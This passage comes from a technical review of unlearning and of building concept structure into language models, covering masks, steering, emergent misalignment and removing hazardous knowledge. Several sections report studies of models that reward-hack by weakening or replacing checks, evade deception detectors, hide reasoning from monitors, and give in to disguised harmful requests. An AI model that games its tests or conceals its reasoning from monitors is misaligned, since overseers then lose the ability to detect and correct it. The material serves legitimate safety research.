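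A comparison with retraining helps explain why some article-specific facts kept high ratios. A model trained without the article could also answer some questions about these facts, presumably by inference from related articles. Switching off the mask removed the facts that the retrained model didn't know and preserved the ones it could infer. This is stronger evidence than low scores alone, because a method that removed too much would also have damaged the inferred facts.

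Two post-hoc methods did worse. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget text, and NPO, a more stable variant, both damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target. Newer post-hoc methods may be more selective. For instance, *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small gates that suppress chosen neurons when the input concerns the forget data.

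NULLs showed no measurable loss of general ability. The NULLs model averaged 56.0 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. But both models were weak, scoring 51 to 64 per cent on the two benchmarks where guessing gives 50, so the comparison might miss a loss that would appear in a stronger model. All the NULLs experiments used models with one billion parameters.

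### Testing the explanation

Using a similar article's mask makes it harder to tell where the shared facts are stored. In the example above, a fact found in two articles ends up mostly in the sinks of both. If the developer switches one article off, the model can still get the fact from the other article's sinks, and the test would count the fact as preserved. The result is the same for the user, but it doesn't show that the shared neurons hold the fact. Running the model with every sink off would show what those neurons hold, but these tests always left some source's mask on.

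Changing the size of the pool gives more direct evidence. Articles share more sinks in a smaller pool, so they should interfere with one another more. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a quarter of Wikipedia. With more overlap, the model had less information about each article when that article's mask was on. With the mask off, it had slightly more than a retrained model did, which suggests that some facts had leaked into the shared neurons. Both results fit the explanation, as do the earlier experiments with stories, in which the sinks stopped isolating memorised text when each story switched on 70 per cent of the pool.

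But the leakage stayed small regardless of how much the articles overlapped, so low interference may not be the only cause of the separation. The 500 shared neurons per block may also be too few to hold the details of so many articles. The researchers varied the pool size and the number of sinks per article, but these tests don't show what adding shared neurons would do. With the overlap held constant, raising the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 with the mask on and had no consistent effect with it off. More sinks let the model learn more about each article without making the article harder to remove.

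### Harry Potter, and what relearning does not test

To test a larger source, the researchers trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, then gave each cluster and the set of books its own mask. With the books' mask off, the model's loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 questions matched those of a model trained on the web text alone. Given the opening words of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with the mask on, and about a city council's business with it off.

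An automated search for prompts that would make the model reproduce the books did no better against the model with the books switched off than against the model trained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on held-out passages. Fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 10 steps in an ordinary model treated with NPO. The NULLs model relearned at about the same rate as the model trained without the books.

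The attack left the books' own sinks switched off, though. The test is therefore good evidence that little of the books had leaked into the rest of the model. It doesn't show that the weights are safe to publish, because anyone who had them and the program that generates the masks could switch the sinks back on.

A developer who wants to publish the model's weights could permanently set a source's sinks to zero, as Ghosal and colleagues suggest, but they only switched masks in their experiments. Permanent deletion would also damage other sources. In the Wikipedia model, deleting one article's 100 sinks would take at least one sink from about 72 per cent of all other articles. Deleting 55 articles this way would remove about half the pool of sinks, so a developer with thousands of deletion requests would have to switch masks instead.

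Whether a switch is enough depends on what the request requires. Yoon and colleagues classify methods that leave the weights unchanged as external filters, not as unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that such methods would probably not satisfy a law that required removing the training data itself.

### Choosing the mask

In the Wikipedia experiment, each question was labelled with the article it came from. A user's question has no such label, so the deployed system has to infer the source. Ghosal and colleagues propose comparing an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers that summarises its content) with a stored embedding for each source and using the mask of the closest match. A question about which of two composers was born first may need both biographies, but the system would switch on the sinks for only one. The tests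 used the correct mask, so they don't show how well the model would answer with the wrong one.

The developer also has to decide before training what counts as a source. Copyright claims may require one mask per publisher or author, while privacy requests may require one per document. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that doesn't match any source defined in advance. Reprints could cause a similar problem, because if 50 websites carry the same news story under 50 identifiers, the model will store much of the story's contents in the shared neurons, as it does with common knowledge.

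### Facts that many sources share

NULLs keeps facts that many sources share, which is the right result for many copyright and privacy requests. A publisher can object to a model reproducing its article, but not to it knowing facts that every newspaper reported. But removing a source may still not achieve what the requester wants. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained without any in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse that could still draw him, because he appeared in people's personal photographs.

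Keeping shared facts defeats the purpose when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge. The basic methods of virology appear in many papers, so training would put them largely in the shared neurons, which no source's switch affects. Switching off every paper on the subject would therefore remove little of this knowledge. In the earlier example, the shared neurons contribute 0.83 to a fact found in 100 articles, and that contribution remains after the developer switches off all 100. A model retrained without those articles would never have been trained on the fact. NULLs matches retraining for one article at a time in the Wikipedia experiment, but this doesn't imply that it would match retraining for a whole subject.

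A developer could instead define all of virology as one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. But this requires accurate topic labels, which NULLs otherwise doesn't need. Virology is much harder to separate from the rest of the web than a set of novels is, and any virology left in other clusters would still train the shared neurons.

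## Acting on traits rather than knowledge: deception, harmful intent and the risk of concealment

Alignment in the narrower sense concerns what a model is disposed to do, such as mislead its users or cheat on a test. A developer who wants to give such a trait a known place in the model's representations must first decide which training examples to label. Even virology is hard to separate from the rest of biology, and deception, unlike virology, has no papers or vocabulary of its own.

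### Why a trait is harder to place than a subject

Text about deception includes court reports, spy novels and advice on spotting fraud. A model that learns from it gains knowledge of deception, which is different from a tendency to deceive. Text in which someone is lying often looks ordinary. "This car has never been in an accident" is honest or dishonest depending on the car's history and on what the seller believes, and neither is in the sentence. A program that labels passages by their content would therefore find discussions of deception but miss many of the lies.

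Removing the concept could also do harm, because a model needs to represent deception to recognise a fraudulent email, follow the plot of a thriller or detect that its own draft answer is misleading. A model without the concept might still mislead people. If training rewards answers that users like, the model can learn to flatter them without representing flattery as dishonest. Deleting red was bound to affect the colour autoencoder's output because reproducing colours was the network's only task, but deleting a model's representation of deception is not guaranteed to change its behaviour.

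### Shared directions behind broad misbehaviour

The best evidence that a trait might have a location comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. One explanation is that the model also learned what kind of author gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

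Researchers then looked for this change in the activations, using the same difference of averages as for steering vectors. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models share some of the attention heads involved, and that activations from one model can partly substitute for another's at those heads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifts activations in similar ways on the narrow training questions and the broad test questions.

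If one direction represented misbehaviour whatever its cause, a developer could anchor or suppress it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that how similar these directions are across models depends on the training data. They compared the directions from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and insecure code. They also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content.

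| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

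Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned, whereas removing its own direction made it less misaligned. Li and colleagues could also use the original model's activations to predict where misbehaviour would appear. The closer a question was to the harmful training data in those activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73. An anchor for harmful intent trained on labelled advice might therefore miss harmful intent in code, much as Fraser's transformer kept colour names separate from hexadecimal codes.

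### Blocking or supplying a trait during fine-tuning

Several methods intervene on such directions to change what a model generalises from fine-tuning. They use directions found in a trained model rather than fixed in advance, but they still test whether controlling one direction during training can control a trait.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning. The researchers identify directions that correspond to an unwanted concept and suppress them throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction v, if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the suppressed activation, the gradient with respect to the original activation is

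g − (g·v)v

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0.5), this is (0.4, −0.3), which is perpendicular to v. Moving an activation along v no longer changes the loss, so fine-tuning has to fit the data in some other way. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the subtraction. In fine-tuning on insecure code, the method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task.

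Neel Nanda, who worked on that paper, offers an explanation in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. An intervention has to be very robust if the only way to do well on the training task is to get around it. But if the data also allow a harmless way to generalise, the intervention only has to make the harmful way harder to learn.

Nadaf tested a similar projection on a model with 14 billion parameters, using directions that were present before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code largely shared one small set of directions.

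Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Applying the projection only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the trait out of the finished weights failed. In one, Nadaf extracted the directions again after the edit and found about 97 per cent of them within the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. These results support intervening during training, though they come from one model and from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

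The projection had a serious drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, and a score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf did not test whether the projection had removed the misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Another of Nadaf's interventions, which stopped fine-tuning from changing certain weight directions, suggests that the two are hard to separate. It reduced broad misalignment somewhat but also lowered the model's score for portraying a competent villain on request from 9.3 to 3.5. When the same restriction was applied to random directions, the score was 9.6.

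Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. Their persona vector, e, is a steering vector that contrasts answers to an evil prompt with answers to a helpful one. During fine-tuning the network computes with

h + αe

where α sets the strength. Since the added vector already makes the harmful training examples more likely, the weights have less need to learn the trait. The developer stops adding the vector after training.

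*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with four harmful data sets. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the training data's subject.

| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steered | Same subject, ordinary | Same subject, steered |
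|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Steering reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average, but it left the narrow behaviour intact only for code. This may explain why Casademunt and colleagues could keep their training task while Nadaf could not. A model seems able to write insecure code without having a reckless character, but giving reckless advice may be part of that character.

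The method did no damage when Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless tasks, including questions in Faroese. It failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Ordinary training raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 66 per cent with weak steering and fell to 38 per cent with strong steering. The steered model may have produced too few good answers to learn from.

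Mixing in 5 per cent of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them low probability, reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3 per cent and preserved the narrow behaviour on all four data sets. This alternative is simpler and required no changes to the activations.

The sign of the steering matters. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a model away from the bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute this to the weights learning to compensate for the subtraction. Projection avoids this problem because it removes the whole component, however large the weights make it.

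Low rates of misbehaviour on standard questions may also give false reassurance. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, with an effect like that of preventative steering. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that this and other common fixes can leave misbehaviour that reappears in contexts resembling the training data, though it did not test preventative steering.

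### When harmful and harmless concepts are entangled

*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a curved boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in a model's activations, and that therefore no intervention can completely remove harmfulness while preserving the rest. The 2026 conference version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, makes the same claim.

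The theorem in the 2025 version is too strong. Under it, any edit that makes the activations independent of a concept must distort them at least as much as replacing every activation with one constant. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, one recording only whether a request is harmful and the other recording its language. Setting the first to its average removes all information about harmfulness, keeps the language and distorts the activations less than replacing them all with a constant would. Fraser's isolated design is meant to create this kind of arrangement. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out placing a concept in advance, but the experiments show how entangled harmfulness is without such placement.

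One intervention added learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter model. The success rate was then 2.5 per cent for plainly harmful requests but averaged 44.9 per cent for disguised ones across six kinds of attack. A method that edited the activations without training cut the rate for disguised requests to 9.3 per cent, but the model's average score in mathematics and coding fell to 7.3, compared with about 44 for the other methods.

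Concept concentration, the proposed remedy, adds text before each refusal in the training data, naming what is harmful about the request. Yang and colleagues expect this to gather harmfulness into a simpler region of the activation space, where an intervention can remove it. With the new data, the attention-head method let through 10.4 per cent of disguised requests, and the model scored 44.3 on mathematics and coding. Training on a different set of reasoning examples had already reduced the attacks' success rate to 17.1 per cent, so much of the improvement may come from teaching the model to examine requests. Like the suppression tests on Steerling-8B, these experiments measure responses to other people's harmful requests, not whether the model would deceive anyone unprompted.

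### The concealment objection, and the reply

Critics in AI safety call training on internal representations "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the classic case, in which a developer penalises bad thoughts detected in a model's activations or written reasoning, and the model learns to have the same thoughts in a form that the detector misses. Nanda considers the loss of an independent test the strongest concern. A detector used only for auditing can reveal a problem that training missed, but it may lose this value once developers train against it.

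Fraser and Wielopolski reply in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that their method "adds no gradient signal against representing any concept". The loss only influences where the model represents the concept, and they expect it to help the model learn the concept. Their claim about the gradient is true of the anchor term, which never rewards a model for lacking the concept.

The reply is weaker for the isolated design, which also pushes every example out of the reserved dimensions. If the labels for deception miss some subtle kind of it, training pushes those examples out without also pulling them in, so the model can lower its loss by representing that kind of deception elsewhere. The result is similar even though no detector is involved, because the part of the concept that the labels missed ends up outside the dimensions the developer controls.

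Even with the anchor term alone, a model could represent deception along the anchor but use a separate representation of it for its computations. Suppose a state contains two numbers that both track deception, a along the anchor and b in some other direction. If the anchor term depends only on a and the model's predictions only on b, training can satisfy both objectives, and suppressing a leaves the behaviour unchanged. Limiting states to length 1 restricts the size of b but still allows it to be substantial. A state with h·v = 0.9 has a component of length √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44 at right angles to the anchor.

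Fraser and Wielopolski list as an open question whether a transformer, unlike the colour autoencoder, might bypass an intervention through its residual connections or through attention to earlier words. In Ye and Cui's experiment with reserved dimensions, probes could still detect the reserved concepts in the other dimensions, which makes this concern realistic.

A second version of this kind can exist without any pressure to hide, because nothing in training removes it. Pressure would arise if the developer kept training the model with the anchored direction suppressed, or penalised activity along it, because relying on the second version would then improve the model's score. The reply therefore holds for the anchor loss, but not for later training against the anchored direction.

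### When concealment arises in practice

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding tasks where cheating earned a reward, but the models were penalised if a detector found signs of deception in their activations. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating and evaded the detector, either because their activations had changed or because they wrote text that didn't trigger it. The penalty encouraged only the evasive text, because in this kind of reinforcement learning the detector's score changes the size of the reward, but no gradient runs through the detector to the activations. The activations shifted even without the penalty. Training reliably produced honest models when the penalty was large enough and the models were kept close enough to the original.

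*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of such experiments, distinguishes this indirect pressure from training that sends gradients directly through a detector. Anchoring is the direct kind, so the result about gradients doesn't apply to it. The shift in activations may matter more. According to the review, general deception detectors that had been nearly perfect scored between 0.38 and 0.66 (chance is 0.5) after reinforcement learning without a detector penalty. A new detector trained on the cheating still identified it perfectly. A direction anchored during pretraining might likewise stop matching deceptive behaviour later, even if no one trained against it.

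Concealment seems more likely when a model has no honest way to earn the reward. The review describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded models for producing the very content a detector looked for while evading the detector. About 30 per cent of the evasion came from changed activations. In *Steering RL Training*, where honest solutions were available, a penalty based on a detector with about 80 per cent accuracy stopped reward hacking in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. (Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend.)

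Leaving internal representations out of training doesn't guarantee transparency either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on a model's final outputs can make its written reasoning look safer than its behaviour. The review recommends keeping some measures unrelated to the training signal. For an anchored model, these could include classifiers trained afterwards on the dimensions outside the anchor.

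### Routing reward hacking into removable weights

Ward and colleagues avoid rewarding evasion by using a monitor to decide which part of a model learns from an episode, rather than how much reward the model gets. Their method extends the idea behind Cloud and colleagues' grid-world agent to language models. Of the methods tested on traits, it comes closest to engineered structure, because the part of the model meant to hold the unwanted behaviour exists before training begins. It also avoids part of the labelling problem, since the monitor labels the model's own actions instead of text about cheating.

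The method adds two small sets of weights to a frozen model, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When the monitor flags an episode as cheating, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. Both adapters learn from all other episodes. The retain adapter also trains alone on separate tasks that offer no chance to cheat, so that it works without the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

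In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, and to return a program that checked the answer. It could cheat by replacing the check, weakening it or substituting an easier problem, but the monitor detected only replaced checks. When training penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the check and instead weakened it in about 26 per cent of episodes. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of episodes before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On a version of the task that made cheating impossible, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. Preventative steering reduced cheating less than routing did and gave worse results on the task.

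This test provides little evidence on whether the forget adapter captures cheating that the monitor misses. A model that already earns full reward by replacing the check gains nothing from another trick, and undetected kinds of cheating rarely appeared in training. Six smaller tasks provide better evidence. In one, the model earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor did not detect "indeed". Under penalties, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. In some of these tasks, the routed model used undetected tricks throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still reduced their use.

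The researchers also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, with only a fifth of the cheating labelled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it never did. The model before fine-tuning cheated on about 30 per cent of tasks, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Deleting an adapter from a frozen model can't by itself bring the cheating rate below that model's original rate, so the retain adapter must have learned to avoid cheating. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had one training run and 99 test tasks.

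Ward and colleagues deliberately chose reinforcement-learning tasks in which penalties teach evasion, so the results don't show how common that problem is. Routing often did worse than penalties on the intended task, and it can fail when the cheating the monitor detects has too little in common with the cheating it misses. Deception is harder to monitor than a replaced check, because a finished conversation may contain no evidence of it. If a monitor never detects a model's deception, routing has nothing to assign to the removable adapter.

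## What would have to hold in large language models

The table compares the six cases of structure built in during training, along with REX, the method from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. REX adds experts to an already trained mixture-of-experts model to hold knowledge of a hazardous subject, then deletes those experts.

| Case | Where the structure lies | Largest model | Items controlled | Labels needed | Removal test passed | Cost |
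|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour autoencoder | One latent axis | A few hundred weights | 1 concept | 0.09% of examples | Deletion removed red and spared cyan; no relearning test | Hand-tuned schedules, uneven results between runs |
| Colour-mixing transformer | One axis of the residual stream | 64 dimensions, 4 layers | 1 concept | 0.12% of lines | None yet | Accuracy within 0.02 of the ordinary model |
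| Steerling-8B | Concept vectors before the output layer | 8 billion parameters | 33,732 concepts | Automatic labels on the whole corpus | Suppression only; no relearning test | Small rise in loss |
| Selective gradient masking | Reserved neurons and attention heads | 254 million | 1 subject | Subject of each article | Relearning as slow as after strict filtering | 5–6% of compute on general text, 38% on neighbouring subjects |
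| GRAM | One module per subject | 5 billion | 4 subjects | Source of each text | Relearning matched filtering (half a million tokens) | Little on general text |
| NULLs | Overlapping sets of neurons | 1 billion | About 6 million articles | Identity of each document | Matched retraining without the article | None measured |
| REX | Experts added after pretraining | 35 billion | 1 subject | A corpus on the subject | Partly survived 250 million tokens of fine-tuning | 1–6 points on a general exam |

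No row combines a large model, many controlled items and a demanding relearning test. Steerling-8B has the most named concepts but no relearning test, while the most demanding test used a model with only 254 million parameters. Extending any of these results to a much larger model requires assumptions that researchers have tested to very different degrees.

### Room for many anchors

Suppressing a few anchors should have little effect on unrelated concepts. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along any given axis, so two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√d. That is 0.125 in Fraser's 64-dimensional transformer and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Steerling-8B. The share of an unrelated concept's squared length that is lost when an anchor is suppressed is the square of this cosine, or about 1.6 per cent in the smaller space and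 0.02 per cent in the larger one. In the larger space, suppressing ten anchors at right angles to one another would remove about 0.24 per cent, and suppressing a thousand would remove about a quarter.

Reserving an axis also worsens a model's performance when nobody suppresses anything. Ordinary training stores many features in overlapping directions, and an axis kept for one concept is no longer available to the others. Ye and Cui's perplexities imply that reserving 16 of 3,072 dimensions raised the loss by about 0.01 and reserving 128 raised it by about 0.10, so the increase grew slightly faster than the number of dimensions. They took those dimensions from a finished model that was already using them, and the loss might rise less in a model trained without them from the start.

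The calculation with random directions also doesn't cover the concepts developers most want to separate, because those concepts are related. Suppose the natural directions for vaccines and biological weapons have a cosine of 0.6. Suppressing one then removes 36 per cent of the other's squared length, however many dimensions the space has. Anchoring the two at right angles would avoid this, but the model would have to represent their shared content twice or somewhere else, and nobody has measured how that affects its accuracy. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski expect that adding anchors will eventually make training harder and the model worse. They want to find the point at which this happens for pairs of concepts with different natural similarity. Finding it in a language model with dozens of anchors would settle most of the question, but Fraser's transformers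 have so far had only one anchor.

Steerling-8B provides the only evidence on thousands of concepts. It uses at most 32 of its supervised concepts at each position. If these had equal strength and random directions in 4,096 dimensions, reading one concept with a true value of 1 would typically give an error of √(31/4,096), or about 0.09, from the other 31. That error is tolerable, but related concepts tend to be active together, and their errors do not average out.

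Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and they project less than 1 per cent at frontier scale. That projection does not cover the module's effect on the model's quality. Their fits to smaller models predicted Steerling-8B's loss to within 0.11, which corresponds to about 10 per cent of the probability given to the correct token, so a smaller drop in quality could go unnoticed.

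Methods that reserve weights have a different limit, because every subject needs its own neurons. Roland and colleagues usually made each module a tenth the size of a feed-forward block, so modules for twenty subjects would triple the size of those blocks. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this growth with overlapping masks, but only for content specific to a source.

### Finding the labels, and their errors

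Fraser labelled 0.12 per cent of the training lines. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same share is 12 billion tokens. People can't label that much text, but classifiers can, and the annotator that Madsen and colleagues built labelled more than a trillion tokens. The computation is also affordable. The best classifier in Rathi and Radford consists of two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, with about 0.45 billion parameters between them. Reading a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes roughly 6. For a model with 100 billion parameters, labelling the whole corpus would therefore add

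2 × 0.45 ÷ (6 × 100) = 0.15 per cent

to the cost of training.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose a concept occurs in 12 billion of the 10 trillion tokens, and a classifier finds all of them but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then produces about 100 billion false labels, or eight for every correct one. Fraser's colour labels were often wrong too, but mostly on colours close to red, whereas many of these errors would fall on unrelated text. A developer who uses the anchor term alone could raise the classifier's threshold until nearly all the labels were right, because the term has no effect on unlabelled examples. A filter can't use such a high threshold, because the model learns from everything the filter misses.

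Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels to test how much errors affect filtering. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In a separate test with unflipped labels, they lowered the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text. This gave a better balance between removed and kept subjects in larger models, but it made the models worse in general.

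Neither this test nor the half-labelled test of GRAM covers labelling errors that follow a pattern. In their blog post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research. A classifier trained on English papers might miss every laboratory protocol written in Chinese, and the reserved weights would then learn nothing from the labelled examples about how the model represents those protocols. Researchers could test this by withholding the labels from one kind of text, such as all virology text in one language, and measuring how much knowledge of it remains in the model after the deletion.

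Getting labels is another difficulty for the largest models. Rathi and Radford took their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer at the frontier has no more capable model to use. Rathi and Radford also found that a classifier for single tokens could outperform the weaker classifier that supplied its labels, while a classifier for whole documents did worse than the one that supplied its labels. Weak labels may therefore be enough if the classifier works token by token.

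### Ways around the edit

Unlike the colour autoencoder, a transformer can pass information around an anchored state. Suppose a developer suppresses the direction for "virus" only at the position where the model is about to answer. The states at "capsid" and "host cell", earlier in the prompt, still identify the topic, and attention can carry that information to the answer position after the edit. Suppressing the direction at every position and layer prevents this, but only for information that lies along that direction. A feed-forward block could still infer the topic from what remains and use the result within the same block, before the next suppression.

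The model may also hold a second copy of the concept. This is likely enough to worry about, because Fraser's transformer represented colour names and hexadecimal codes separately, and Ye and Cui could still detect concepts outside their reserved dimensions. But both results come from probes, which cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect. The next stage of *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* includes a causal test. If the model is still good at equations that contain red after the anchor is suppressed, it has another way to compute the answer. If accuracy drops to chance, it would be useful to keep training the model with the anchor suppressed and see how quickly it learns another way.

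Deleting weights leaves fewer routes to the knowledge, but much of it can remain, as the REX experiments show. In Qwen3.5, accuracy on biosecurity questions was 62.9 per cent after the added experts were deleted, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original model and 25 per cent for guessing. The whole procedure up to that point had removed only about a third of the score above chance. In Gemma 4, it removed a sixth. The remaining knowledge was in the original experts and in weights that the method never updates, such as the attention blocks.

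This is harder than building the structure in from the start, because the knowledge had already spread through the model. The relearning results for selective gradient masking suggest that much less knowledge remains after removal when the structure is built in early. But the models in those experiments were too small to be tested by asking them questions.

### Knowledge that both uses need

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous requests in the same field share so much vocabulary and syntax that a model represents them similarly in its early and middle layers and separates them mainly in deeper ones. If this is right, an edit to the early layers would affect both kinds of request.

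Some harmful and legitimate uses require the same content, such as the steps for growing a virus. No arrangement of weights can separate identical content, so the developer has to control which requests the model answers or who can use it.

The REX results show how an average can hide damage from overlap. On Intern-S2, the full procedure lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 85.0 to 81.0. For comparison, the original model was given the procedure's final clean-up step, a light application of the unlearning method RMU, with no experts added or deleted. The two versions scored nearly the same outside biology and health but very differently within them.

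| Intern-S2 version | Ten biology and health subjects | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up only | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Experts deleted, then clean-up | 68.2 | 83.2 |

Some of the 17.6-point gap may be unavoidable. Measuring how much would require a version of Intern-S2 trained without the hazardous text, but the team worked with models that were already trained.

When the content is only partly shared, a developer could try splitting each training example. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for image generation in *Pristine Models*. They divided the caption "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" into an identity, "An assault rifle", and a shared description, "A dark object resting on sand". They gave the identity to a removable branch of the network and the description to a permanent branch, so the permanent branch could learn about light and sand from pictures of rifles.

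In the main test, 131 classes of dogs and related animals were permitted and 869 other classes were to be removed. With the removable branch detached, the model almost never produced a recognisable object from the 869 classes. On a standard measure of image quality, its images of the permitted classes scored closer to those of a model trained on everything than to those of a model trained only on the permitted classes.

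A simpler baseline, which anonymised the forbidden objects in the captions, also reduced recognisable forbidden objects to 3 per cent, so much of the effect may come from rewriting the captions. The method would be harder to apply to text. Sand looks the same with or without a rifle on it, but a protocol for growing a virus has no obvious harmless part that would be left after removing the dangerous content.

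Researchers could use filtering to find out how much of the problem lies in the subject itself. They could train a series of models with increasingly strict filters and score each one on vaccine research and on a safe stand-in for weapons work. If both scores fell together at every setting, the overlap would be in the subject matter, and assigning the knowledge to particular weights would probably not help.

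### Working the knowledge out again

A model can sometimes infer a missing fact from others it has learned, as Ghosal and colleagues found when they retrained a model with a Wikipedia article left out of its training data. A model that reasons better should be able to infer more.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which removal works better as models grow, then starts to work worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. They found no such reversal in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, but models of that size can learn little from either source. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, could already use a passage supplied with the question.

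None of the removal tests in the table gave the model a search tool. If an agent can search the web, deleting published facts from the model probably offers little protection. Removing skills that take a lot of practice to learn may offer more, but distinguishing the two cases would require longer tasks than multiple-choice questions. An experiment could give an edited model, a filtered model and an ordinary model the same search tools and time to reason, then compare how often each finishes a task in the removed subject and the resources each uses.

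Rathi and Radford see an advantage even if the knowledge can be recovered, because a model that has to work a subject out step by step writes far more reasoning about it, which gives a monitor more to detect. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and if the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning.

Deleting a module also creates a problem if the model keeps learning after release, because any new text on the module's subject then updates the weights that remain. The developer could instead keep the module attached during all later training and delete it from each copy before release, as REX did for fine-tuning.

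### What survives post-training

After pretraining, developers turn a model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. Both steps can change the weights that the structure was meant to keep free of knowledge of a subject. The REX team tested the effect of the first step by fine-tuning each model on 250 million tokens of instructions, with the life-sciences parts removed. The table gives percentage accuracy on biosecurity questions.

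| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| RMU, before fine-tuning | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU, after | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| REX, before fine-tuning | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, after, with the experts attached until the end | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| REX, after, with the experts deleted beforehand | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

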